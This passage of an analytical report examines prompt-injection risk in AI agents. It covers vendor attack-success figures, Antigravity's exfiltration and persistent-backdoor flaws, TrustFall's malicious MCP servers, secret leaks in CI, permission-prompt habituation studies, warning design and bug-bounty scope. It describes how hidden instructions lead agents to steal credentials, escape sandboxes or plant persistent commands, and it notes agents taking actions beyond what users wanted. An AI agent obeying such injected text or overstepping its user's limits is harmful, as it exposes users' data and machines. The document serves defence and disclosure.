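System cards are the main public source of measured rates. Anthropic reported in its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 that the model's largest gains in agentic safety were in resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives figures from the card, including results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. OpenAI revised its results in *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports them. Some of the attacks in OpenAI's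 tests came from GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. The security vendor NeuralTrust discusses another test from the GPT-5.6 card, one that used known attacks on connectors, which link a model to services such as a mailbox.

| Model and test | What the figure counts | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent | Successful attacks across 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
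| Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark | Success after 15 attempts | 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct injection by GPT-Red | Successful attempts | About 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect injection | Successful attempts, averaged over test environments | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, known attacks on connectors | Score for resisting, where 1 is perfect | 1.000 | NeuralTrust |

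This table doesn't show which of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is safer, because the 2.0 percent figure allows the attacker 15 tries, while the 3.77 percent figure is an average over single attempts. The browser result describes Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software, so another company that builds a browser agent on the same model may not get the same protection. Even for one model, results depend heavily on the choice of attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol has a perfect score against known attacks on connectors but a clearly imperfect one in the indirect tests.

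The attacker's skill may matter most. OpenAI had GPT-Red and human testers attack an older model, GPT-5.1, in the same indirect injection scenarios. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 percent of the scenarios, and the humans did in 13 percent. A vendor that had tested only with people would have published a figure about one-sixth as high for the same product.

The browser result of zero doesn't exclude a true success rate of 2.3 percent, because at that rate a test of 129 independent scenarios would still find no successful attacks about one time in twenty. The test also covers only the kinds of attack Anthropic thought to include. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar caution about the company's alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

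The Gray Swan figure shows why a single point on the curve isn't enough. Suppose it means that 2 percent of scenarios were broken at least once in 15 attempts. Two agents could both match that figure and still be very different products for someone choosing between them. If every scenario has the same small weakness, with a chance of about 0.13 percent per attempt, 1,000 attempts would succeed against 74 percent of scenarios. If 2 percent of scenarios are easy to break and the rest resist every attempt, 1,000 attempts would still succeed against only 2 percent.

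Google has published less. According to VentureBeat, its late-2025 model card for Gemini 3 describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than earlier models but gives no absolute attack success rates. A reader can't use a relative improvement in the formula without knowing the earlier models' rate.

These figures also go out of date quickly, so an entry that gives a rate without a model version is soon useless. OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra reports better resistance to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol had. Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 includes prompt injection tests, and the card for Fable and Mythos 5.2, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed in November, has another section on the subject.

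The mail assistant's vendor shouldn't copy these numbers into its own entry. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages measure attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product. The vendor needs to test the whole assistant, with its safeguards on, against the effect named in the entry, because a model that ignores 97 percent of hostile instructions overall may still often follow instructions to change a phone number.

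### General admissions that injection will persist

OpenAI and David C both warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never go away, OpenAI in a post about Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent, and David C in an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Their warnings give users a reason not to wait for an immune version of any agent, and so to treat susceptibility to injection as an accepted risk rather than a known issue.

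A general admission that the model can be misled is little help in judging any one product. It applies both to a mail assistant whose code holds every outgoing message for approval and to one that sends whatever the model writes. A stranger's email might mislead the model equally often in both, but only the second would forward a bank statement without approval. To choose between them, a user would need to know the worst possible effect, how often the model is misled and what safeguards exist, all of which the general admission leaves out.

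The admission is also a poor excuse for leaving a particular route open. According to The Hacker News, vendors had patched a series of injection flaws in AI tools by April 2026, including Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. In those two, instructions submitted through an ordinary web form could lead an agent to leak private data. The patches closed the reported routes, even though they presumably did not make the underlying models immune to injection.

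### Google Antigravity's known-issues page

Google did not keep these things separate in Antigravity, a coding application whose agent edits files, runs commands and browses the web. Google released it on November 18, 2025. Users saw a warning about data exfiltration when they first opened it, according to *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* by the security firm PromptArmor, and the recommended settings let the agent decide when a person should review its plans and commands. Antigravity also lets users run several agents at once and check on them later. PromptArmor found it extremely implausible that people working this way would review every action, so they were unlikely to notice the exfiltration Google had warned them about.

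PromptArmor demonstrated that hidden text in an online guide could make the agent collect a user's credentials and send them to an attacker. Google may never be able to stop the model from following such text, but the attack also relied on two defects that Google could have fixed without a better model. A setting prevented the agent's file reader from opening the credentials file, but the agent read it through the terminal instead. Google's default list of permitted websites also included one where anyone can record incoming requests. PromptArmor did not report these defects because Google had already given a broad warning that it knew about data exfiltration.

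Google published a page of known issues within days of launching Antigravity. It started the page after researchers began sending in reports, according to Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. Johann Rehberger, who wrote the post, had reported some of the same flaws to the makers of Windsurf in May 2025, before Google licensed Windsurf's code and built Antigravity on it. The page listed two issues, data exfiltration and code execution, both through prompt injection. Willison noted that reports of known issues earned no bounty and that Google was working on fixes.

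Careful readers disagreed about what the page covered. Willison took it to include injections through the browser agent, but the text reproduced in Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) lists the browser agent as "out of scope for this known issues article". Under that wording, PromptArmor's main attack, which sent the data out through the browser agent, may not have been a listed issue.

Google used the page to close reports that did not match it well. Deadbits' *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025) describes a report that Google rejected on November 20 as intended behavior. Antigravity marked its own privileged messages with a special tag but did not remove that tag from web pages, so a stranger's page could imitate a message from the application. Google linked to a known issue about data theft through images. The attack succeeded every time with the tag and less often without it,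 so removing the tag from fetched pages would have helped, though it would not have prevented all prompt injection.

Mindgard, an AI security company, reported a more serious flaw on November 19. A stranger's project could include a rules file that led the agent to overwrite Antigravity's global configuration. The attacker's commands then ran whenever the application started, even with no project open or after the user had uninstalled and reinstalled it. Google closed the report on November 21 as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and said it already knew about the issue. These answers are inconsistent, because Google was supposed to be fixing the known issues, and intended behavior would not need a fix.

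Mindgard objected the same day, and Google reopened the report. On November 25, Google widened the exfiltration entry from images alone to "multiple vectors" without telling Mindgard. Mindgard published its findings that day. Google then replied that it had filed a bug with the product team and that the flaw had not at first seemed severe enough for a reward.

Mindgard's stronger argument rests on Google's published terms, under which Google should have treated the report as new. The entry on code execution covered only the settings under which the agent may run commands automatically, and Google asked people to report attacks that worked with automatic execution off, as Mindgard's did. Neither entry mentioned a backdoor that survives reinstallation. Mindgard also argued that the flaw wasn't prompt injection, because Antigravity is designed to obey rules files. That argument is weaker because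 the rules came from a stranger's project and the agent followed them against the user's interests.

Mindgard also found that Google's documentation named the wrong root folder when it said the agent could reach only files in the workspace and the application's root folder. Anyone who relied on this would have watched the wrong folder, and removing the backdoor meant manually finding and deleting a file in the right one. A separate setting was supposed to keep the agent from writing outside the workspace, but it did not stop the attack. If Google had filled in an entry like the mail assistant's, it would have listed both limits on file access under existing safeguards, and testing them might have exposed the mistakes. The dialog that asked users to trust a folder mentioned data exfiltration and data loss but not the worst effect, an attacker running commands on the user's computer.

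On November 28, The Mainstream (2025) quoted a statement in which Google encouraged researchers to report vulnerabilities so that the company could "identify and address them quickly".

### What Google later fixed

A report in January 2026 went much better. Antigravity has a secure mode that restricts network access, prevents the agent from writing outside the working folder and runs commands in a sandbox. *Vuln in Google's Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* (CyberScoop, 2026) describes it as Google's highest security setting for its agents. Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security found a way around it (*Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity*, 2026). Antigravity's file search tool ran before the secure mode's checks applied and passed its search text unchecked to another program, so an injected instruction could run code on the user's computer.

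Google received the report on January 7, accepted it on January 24, marked the flaw as fixed on February 28 and awarded a bounty on March 26. This attack could begin with prompt injection, as the rejected ones had. One difference was that Google had said what secure mode would prevent, and Lisichkin showed the attack working with secure mode on and automatic execution off. But Mindgard's attack had also worked with automatic execution off, so the clearer promise about secure mode may not be the only reason Google handled the two reports differently.

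The invitation to report attacks that work with automatic execution off was still in use in March, when *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (NDevTK, 2026) quoted it. NDevTK had found that an agent could change a trusted project's editor settings without asking, which could lead to a program running. Google has since restricted that route, at least for users in strict mode. Version 2.1.1, released on June 22, 2026, makes the agent ask those users before it touches the settings folder, according to a reply to Erick_Joseph in the Google developer forum thread *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?* A release on November 9 added approval before the browser agent downloads a file, according to Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates &amp; Release Notes* (2026).

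It is less clear whether the flaw Mindgard reported was fixed. The company's disclosure record, *Google Antigravity IDE Persistent Code Execution* (2025), lists dates for discovery, disclosure and publication but none for a fix.

Data theft through images, which was on the original known-issues page, still worked seven months later. In June 2026, *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) showed that a hostile web page could get the agent to read a secret key and display an image whose web address contained the key, which sent it to the attacker's server. The agent asked the user to approve a "visual debug token" but showed neither the command nor the destination.

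Odson and Morris say there is no single line of code to patch, because the attack combines the model's susceptibility to manipulation with several features that work as intended. That is true of the whole attack, but Google could still have stopped the application from fetching images from arbitrary addresses, or made the approval window show the actual command and destination. "Known issue" was a fair label for this route in November 2025, but the route was still open in June 2026. By then, Google should have given users either a date for the fix or an entry saying it had accepted the risk.

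## Warning users at the moment they grant access

Users of the mail assistant take on risk when they connect a mailbox or switch off a confirmation step, and a warning can affect that decision only if they see it then. People tend to open a help page after something has gone wrong, so the vendor may describe every accepted risk accurately there and still have users who know of none of them.

In *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report from the security company Adversa AI, Utevsky observes that most people install a coding agent, run it and accept the defaults. Even someone who reads the settings may not recognize a risk. One setting in the report is named like an ordinary feature switch, but it lets a downloaded project start programs on the user's computer. The person who read the documentation may also be someone other than the user, such as an administrator who approved the product for a whole company.

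### Five places for a warning

| Place | When the user meets it | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust dialog | Once, before the agent starts work in a folder or account | The user can still refuse everything | One answer covers things the user hasn't seen, including later changes |
| Permission prompt | Before each risky action | It can show the exact action | People stop reading prompts that appear often |
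| Risk label | Beside the switch for a feature | The user is already deciding about that feature | A short label can't explain who might attack or what they could do |
| Safer mode | When the user turns it on | Code can close a route even if the user never notices an attack | The people who need it may not turn it on |
| Default setting | Only if they go looking | It protects people who read nothing | Users may not know that the vendor made a choice for them |

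The vendor should choose the default before designing the warnings, because a safe default leaves fewer people to warn. If the mail assistant holds every outgoing message for approval by default, the vendor can put its strongest warning beside the switch that turns approval off. A warning at first launch, like the one Antigravity's users saw, comes before the user has a particular task in mind.

According to Microsoft's *Workspace Trust*, the code editor VS Code can keep a folder open in Restricted Mode, which disables debugging and automated tasks. If the user tries to run a task, the editor prompts them to decide whether they trust the folder, so they know why the prompt appeared. If they cancel, the restrictions stay on.

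Claude Code asks users at the start whether they trust the folder. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* complains that there is "no middle ground", since anyone who declines can't use the tool. In its example, a programmer trusts their own project and, months later, uses Claude Code in the same folder to review changes proposed by strangers. The original answer was sensible when the folder contained only the programmer's own work, but it didn't cover strangers' changes.

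### TrustFall and consent to a folder

A software project can include definitions of MCP servers, programs that supply tools to an agent and sometimes run on the user's own computer. In Claude Code, a project could also include settings that approved its own servers. Utevsky found that when someone downloaded a hostile project and accepted Claude Code's trust dialog, the attacker's server started immediately with all the user's privileges. It could read stored passwords and the source code of other projects, and keep a connection open to the attacker. The server ran before the user had asked for anything, so the language model was not involved. The user then saw the normal opening screen.

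According to Adversa, Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model. Adversa sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in the flaw looking serious. By its account, Anthropic regards the trust dialog as the security boundary for everything in a project's configuration, and a user who accepts the dialog has consented to all of it. In October 2025, Anthropic had patched a flaw, found by Check Point Research, that crossed this boundary by letting a project's servers start before the dialog appeared. In TrustFall, the server started after the user had accepted, so Anthropic considered that the boundary had worked as designed.

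Anthropic's rule is clear, and Adversa did not contest it. Utevsky objected instead that the consent dialog no longer told users what they were authorizing.

Before version 2.1, the dialog warned that a project's server definitions could execute code. Users could trust everything, trust the folder but keep its servers off, or refuse. The newer dialog asks, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and says that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". It doesn't mention servers and no longer lets users trust the folder while keeping its servers off.

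Adversa has the stronger argument, even if Anthropic is right about where the boundary lies. If one dialog is the whole boundary, its wording is part of the product's security, and removing the warning weakened that security. The word "execute" does give some notice, and programmers know that building a stranger's project can run the stranger's code. But "here" suggests that the effects stay inside the folder, while a server can reach anything the user can. "Be able to" also suggests something the agent might do later, but a program may start as soon as the user presses Enter.

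Utevsky also found that Anthropic treated two kinds of dangerous settings differently. When a project tries to turn off Claude Code's permission prompts, Claude Code shows a second warning in red, with "No, exit" already selected. The settings that approve servers triggered no second warning, although they let an attacker's program run without the model choosing any action. According to Adversa, Anthropic replied that the two operate on different surfaces, and that the extra warning is defense in depth on one of them, which doesn't mean the other lacks a boundary. Users see only the dialogs and would reasonably assume that the red one marks the greater danger, even if Anthropic's distinction is a consistent way to classify bug reports.

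By the time of TrustFall, Anthropic had issued three patches in six months for settings that a hostile project could misuse, each covering only the reported setting. Utevsky proposed addressing all such settings together. Under the proposal, project files could not approve servers, and Claude Code would ask about each new server separately, with refusal as the default. Teams that share servers would have to opt in once in their personal settings, which would probably be less inconvenient than a stolen password.

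### What changed after the report

In Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, consent to the folder is still the deciding step. A downloaded project can't approve its own servers while the folder is untrusted, and Anthropic lists them as pending. Once the user accepts the trust dialog, the project's own approvals can take effect. Anthropic also says project servers have their own approval prompt, which some sessions skip. An approval inside the project presumably still answers that prompt for the user. The same security page describes the trust dialog without quoting it, so it is unclear whether the dialog mentions servers again.

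Datadog Security Labs found related behavior that summer in Claude Code 2.1.185 and Codex CLI 0.143.0, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal. Once the user agreed to trust a project, both agents ran code from it before the user had typed a first request. Codex started the project's server, while Claude Code could be made to run a program from the project instead of Git, the standard tool for tracking code changes.

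Codex did ask again about hooks, commands that run automatically when a certain event occurs. The user had to review the hook's exact definition, but not the contents of any file it referred to. Vaughan (2026) argues in *Before the First Prompt* that Codex has defenses, and that the practical question is whether a developer's workflow activates them.

Anthropic has continued to restrict individual features, reducing what a single answer from the user authorizes. In August, Anthropic (2026) stopped a project's settings from turning on automatic connections for Remote Control, which lets a person operate a session from another device. In November, it stopped additional folders in a session from registering plugin sources until the user accepts a trust dialog for the folder.

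### The four dialogs compared

After Anthropic's reply, Adversa tested three more coding agents that run in a terminal. All four, including Anthropic's, started a project's servers as soon as the user accepted the folder. Adversa concluded that this was a shared convention and that it no longer made sense to report it to each vendor separately. The table shows the dialogs as Utevsky described them in May 2026.

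| Tool | Mentions tool servers? | Lists each server? | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Gemini CLI's dialog was the most informative. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* notes that its list of names gives a careful reader something to inspect. The user can see from a name that something will start, but not what it will do. The project's author also chooses the names, and Utevsky expects an attacker to pick a dull one such as "linter", the usual word for a program that checks code for mistakes.

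Showing the full command would tell users more if they can read commands and all of it fits on the screen. Utevsky mentions a later finding that Cursor's dialog for installing a server let part of the command scroll out of view. The mail assistant's approval window would have the same fault if it cut off long addresses.

The default answer is the simplest of the three to change. In all four dialogs, users who pressed Enter without reading accepted. If refusal were the default, careless users would be safer and everyone else would need one more keystroke. Anthropic's red warning already defaulted to refusal.

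### Automated runs have no moment of consent

Many software teams run coding agents on build servers, which test each proposed change automatically. Nobody is there to answer a dialog, so Claude Code doesn't show one. Anthropic's documentation stated in August that Claude Code disables trust verification in non-interactive runs. Anthropic's official GitHub add-on also enabled a project's servers automatically.

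Utevsky showed the effect on one of Adversa's own test projects. A hostile server definition in the project's code made the build machine send its stored secrets, including a planted key, to an outside address. On a real project, anyone who can propose a change could try this, and the secrets might include the team's credentials for publishing its software.

Under Anthropic's rule, a project becomes trusted when a user accepts the dialog, but in an unattended run nobody has accepted it. Whoever set up the automation couldn't have seen changes that strangers hadn't yet written, and someone who sets up an agent to review proposed changes presumably does so because they don't trust them yet. This weakens any argument Anthropic could make that setting up the automation was consent to all its future runs. A contract that relies on consent therefore needs a separate rule for unattended runs.

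According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, Gemini CLI exits with an error in automated environments if the folder trust feature is on and nobody has trusted the folder. Someone then has to grant trust deliberately. For Claude Code, Utevsky recommends keeping the agent off machines that process strangers' changes. If a team needs it in automation, Utevsky recommends running it only on changes that a person has already reviewed and keeping production credentials elsewhere.

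Claude Code does have rules for some other questions that arise when no user is there to answer. In auto mode, Claude Code asks the user after its reviewing model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total. In an unattended run, it ends the process instead, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. With an optional setting from November, Claude Code denies any action that would otherwise wait for permission, then continues working.

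The mail assistant needs a similar rule if it prepares a summary at six every morning. Any outgoing message should wait until the user wakes up and approves it. If the vendor let unanswered requests go through after an hour, an attacker would only have to send the hostile email at night.

### How well people read permission prompts

Anthropic's earlier article on auto mode reported that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave 97 percent in August. These figures don't prove that users aren't reading the prompts, because most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful reader would approve nearly all of those too. A better test is to show people a dangerous command and see what they do.

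Anthropic had a research vendor test whether 1,053 paid professional testers would refuse a dangerous command in a permission prompt. The testers worked on coding tasks in a special environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent.

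Auto mode let through 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them. The other 110, about a tenth of the total, got past both. Asking the testers to check auto mode's decisions would have added very little protection.

Early in a session, testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands, compared with about 5 percent after they had seen 50 or more prompts. This fits habituation, in which people stop noticing a warning they see repeatedly. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw it late may have been the ones who click through prompts faster. Habituation within a session also can't be the whole problem, because testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on.

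The study may underestimate how carefully people protect their own work, because the testers had none of their own code at stake. Anthropic also published it to support a change to its product, so an independent study would be more convincing. Still, the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is so large that these weaknesses probably don't reverse the result.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about terminal commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A vendor that adds prompts for safety may therefore lead more users to turn them all off.

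Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections presumably have nothing to do with security, since a safe plan may still not be what the user wanted. But they suggest that people read questions that are rare and concern their own goals. The mail assistant's vendor could apply this by asking "Send your March bank statement to this new address?" instead of "Allow the send_mail action?"

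Anthropic responded to the problem by changing the default. From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. In October, it announced that most of its Claude apps would follow. To support the change, Anthropic cited data from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. Another model graded the sessions, and people who choose auto mode may use it for different work, so the mode may not explain the whole difference.

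Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even without permission checks, only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the models themselves provided nearly all the resistance in that test.

Auto mode makes mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it allowed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic called the mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. For most people, auto mode seems to be a better default, provided the vendor tells them that the product will no longer ask for approval.

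### OpenAI's risk labels and Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (February 2026) announced a safer mode, along with a single "Elevated Risk" label for a short list of features in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and Codex. In Codex, the label appears on the settings screen where a developer gives the agent internet access, next to an explanation of what will change, which risks this may bring and when the access is appropriate.

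The warning is well timed because the developer is deciding whether to grant access. But users can't learn from the label alone who might attack or what harm could result, so they depend on the explanation beside it. OpenAI says it will remove the label from a feature once it judges that better safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk for general use, but it gives no threshold. When a label is gone, users can't tell whether attacks now succeed one time in a hundred or one in a million. OpenAI could solve this by publishing the measured attack success rate each time it removes a label.

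ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode restricts web browsing to stored copies of pages, so the model can't send data out by requesting an address. The mode also limits or turns off images in answers, file downloads, live connections to other services, and the agent that acts on websites. These limits are deterministic, so users don't have to recognize an attack or even know that one has happened.

The mode does more to stop data from leaving than to stop hostile text from coming in. Hidden instructions in a stored page or an uploaded document could presumably still distort an answer. Workplace administrators can also allow selected apps and particular actions within them, so the protection at work depends partly on those choices.

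OpenAI first offered Lockdown Mode to organizations, describing it as a setting for a small group of people such as executives and saying that most users didn't need it. It extended the mode to personal accounts in June. Someone who keeps a relative's medical letters in their inbox has good reason to use it but may still not think of themselves as a likely target. The mode also removes many of the features that make a connected assistant useful, so few people will want it on all the time. OpenAI suggests it for particular moments as well as particular users. That approach would suit the mail assistant, whose users could turn on a similar mode before asking about their bank letters and turn it off afterwards.

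### Asking Cowork's users to spot an attack

In January 2026, Anthropic released Cowork, a general-purpose agent built on Claude Code for people who don't program. The help page at launch told users to keep sensitive files away from it and to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, Willison (2026) wrote that it was unfair to ask this of people who aren't programmers, but also credited Anthropic with being honest about the risk.

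That week, PromptArmor demonstrated that hidden instructions could get Cowork to upload a user's files. It also made a related complaint, according to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026), that Anthropic was telling users to withhold sensitive files from Cowork while encouraging them to let it organize their desktops. Many people keep sensitive files on their desktops, so they could hardly follow both suggestions.

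By November, Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* gave more specific advice. It still tells users to monitor for suspicious actions, but says they shouldn't expect to check every command. They should look for signs such as Claude opening files or websites they hadn't mentioned, or doing more than they asked. This is easier to follow and might help users catch a clumsy attack. It would help much less with the mail assistant, which has to open all of the day's mail to summarize it, so reading a bank statement would look like part of the job.

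The page also warns that Claude could act on hostile instructions before the user notices, and that scheduled tasks may run while the user is away. It advises against scheduling tasks that involve sensitive files, sending messages or making purchases. Users can follow this advice in advance, along with the page's suggestions to give Cowork its own folder and to switch to manual approval for sensitive work. The page ends by stating that users remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, but this doesn't help them spot an attack.

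### Two warnings for the mail assistant

Suppose a user is about to switch on automatic sending, which removes the approval step. A poor warning would read:

> AI can make mistakes. Use this feature only with content you trust, and monitor the assistant for suspicious activity.
>
> [Continue]

The first sentence suggests an accident, such as a misspelled name, when the danger is deliberate theft. The user can't restrict the feature to trusted content, because anyone can email them. They also can't monitor an assistant that sends mail while they are doing something else, and the only button in the warning accepts the risk.

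Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* has a better model. In its example, an innocent-looking email contains invisible text that tells Claude to retrieve the user's bank statements. A reader can picture this without knowing the term "prompt injection". The mail assistant's warning could be just as concrete:

> Let the assistant send mail without asking you?
>
> Anyone who emails you can hide instructions in their message. If the assistant follows them, it could send your private mail, such as a bank statement, to a stranger. You may not notice, and you can't take the message back.
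>
> [Keep asking me] (selected)
>
> [Send without asking, but only to addresses I have approved]
>
> [Send to anyone without asking]

This version names the attacker, the worst effect and the safer choice. Pressing Enter keeps the protection on. The middle option resembles the one in Claude Code's older dialog, and it gives people who are tired of prompts an alternative to removing every limit. Code in the send function has to enforce this option, using full addresses, or users would get less protection than the warning describes.

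Even the better warning can't help a user recognize a hostile email or make the model less likely to obey one. It also doesn't include the likelihood of an attack, and a percentage might not help people who don't know how many hostile emails they will receive. Some users will choose the last option without reading the warning. The middle option also leaves some risk, because a hidden instruction could still cause the model to send a private letter to an approved colleague who shouldn't see it.

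The user's consent can't cover everyone affected, either. An inbox contains other people's messages, and a friend who wrote about an illness never saw the dialog. The user also consents only to the assistant as it was at the time. If the vendor later lets the assistant attach files from the user's computer, an attacker could use a hostile email to steal much more than the warning described, so the vendor should switch automatic sending off and ask again.

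## Setting the bug bounty scope

A vendor's bug bounty rules list the failures it will pay to learn about. The rules are therefore part of the security contract, even though few users read them. Suppose the mail assistant's vendor promises that, by default, no message leaves without the user's approval. If the vendor also pays for reports of ways around the approval step, researchers have a reason to test the promise. If it excludes everything involving AI, the promise may still be true, but fewer outsiders will have checked it.

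It is harder to tell from an exclusion what a vendor will tolerate. In its May 2026 rules, Anthropic said it was working on a general fix for bypasses of Claude Code's permission prompt. It still welcomed reports of them but expected to close many as duplicates, so the bypasses were known issues, not accepted risks. Under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, a researcher can receive public credit for an unpaid report if it leads to a fix.

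A vendor can prevent misreadings by giving a reason next to each exclusion. It may already be fixing the flaw, as Google supposedly was for the ineligible issues in Antigravity. It may also have accepted the risk, want the report sent through another channel, or never have promised to stop that kind of attack.

### What AI vendors' policies cover

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) looked for the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors that the market research firm Gartner lists in nine product categories. These policies are a company's published rules for reporting security flaws, with or without payment. They found 168 documents, some little more than a contact address. They then analyzed the 48 policies that mention AI and traced earlier versions through web archives, with data up to August 2025.

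Ninety-six of the vendors, or 36 percent, had no public channel for reports. About 40 percent ran a paid bounty, 16 percent took reports without paying, and the rest offered only a contact. Just 18 percent mentioned AI risks, although about half of the AI model suppliers did. The table shows how many times the policies put some common kinds of flaw in or out of scope.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
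|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failures of authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Extraction of the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

No policy excludes flaws that let someone reach data or functions they shouldn't. Most policies that mention prompt injection accept reports of it, but most that mention jailbreaks don't accept reports of them. The prompt injection row is hard to interpret because one company may use the term for a third party's attack on a user and another for anything hostile a user types.

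Vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight wanted a demonstrated impact, and seven regarded the behavior as expected. Five objected that researchers couldn't reproduce the result reliably, four considered the risk low, and two said they couldn't patch the flaw. A researcher can answer some of these objections with better evidence, such as a file stolen through the flaw to demonstrate impact. But a better demonstration may not persuade a vendor that regards the behavior as expected, because the two sides disagree about what the product should do.

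Only 33 programs published prices for AI flaws. Twenty of these used the same price list for AI flaws and ordinary ones. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the worst ordinary one.

Piao and colleagues couldn't see the scope of the private programs that ten of the vendors run. A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may also still accept reports about it. Of the 264 vendors, 115 had a reporting channel but didn't address AI in their own policies. One was Cursor, which makes a coding application and had nonetheless patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run code. Some of these companies use platforms such as HackerOne, where researchers can select an AI category even if the vendor's own policy has none.

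The counts are also small. Only 14 entries concern prompt injection, so a few new policies could change the results, and several large vendors have rewritten their rules since August 2025. Piao and colleagues placed OpenAI among the companies that send AI issues to an unpaid channel, but OpenAI opened a paid program for some of these issues seven months after the data ends.

### The rules at OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

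When OpenAI started its first bug bounty in 2023, it excluded model safety issues because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. OpenAI partly reversed this on March 25, 2026, when it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The program covers hijacked agents but still excludes jailbreaks.

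The table compares that program's rules with those of three other vendors. Google's rules date from October 2025, Microsoft's were last revised in April 2026, and Anthropic's are from May 2026.

| Vendor | What an injection must do | Who must suffer | Main exclusions | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Make an agent take a harmful action or leak sensitive data, at least 50% of the time | The agent's user | Jailbreaks and content problems without demonstrable impact | Up to $7,500 |
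| Google | Change an account or its data, or leak sensitive data without approval | The account's owner | Jailbreaks and other content problems | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers |
| Microsoft | Take data or perform privileged actions | Someone other than the attacker | Leaked system prompts, content problems, and patterns awaiting a broad fix | Up to $8,000 for manipulating the model's response, and $30,000 for the best-paid flaws |
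| Anthropic | Not specified | Not specified | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations | $100 if a report leads to a change in the documentation, at Anthropic's discretion |

The OpenAI, Google and Microsoft rules all require a victim. If a user persuades the mail assistant to write something offensive, none of the three companies would normally pay, because the only person affected asked for it. If a stranger's email causes the assistant to forward a bank statement, the attack could qualify under all three sets of rules, provided it works often enough to meet OpenAI's requirement.

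#### OpenAI's two programs

According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the program pays its top reward of $7,500 for reports of severe, consistently reproducible issues that include clear recommendations for reducing the risk. The program covers the Atlas browser, Codex, connectors and other tools that act for a user or read the user's data.

OpenAI pays far more for ordinary security flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports base rewards of up to $30,000 for critical flaws and $100,000 for exceptional ones. Some difference makes sense, because a flaw in OpenAI's servers might expose every customer at once, while a hijacked agent may expose one person at a time. But researchers will notice the gap when choosing what to work on. OpenAI can also move a report from one program to the other,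 which could change the reward for reporting the same mailbox theft by tens of thousands of dollars.

#### Google's use of the term "prompt injection"

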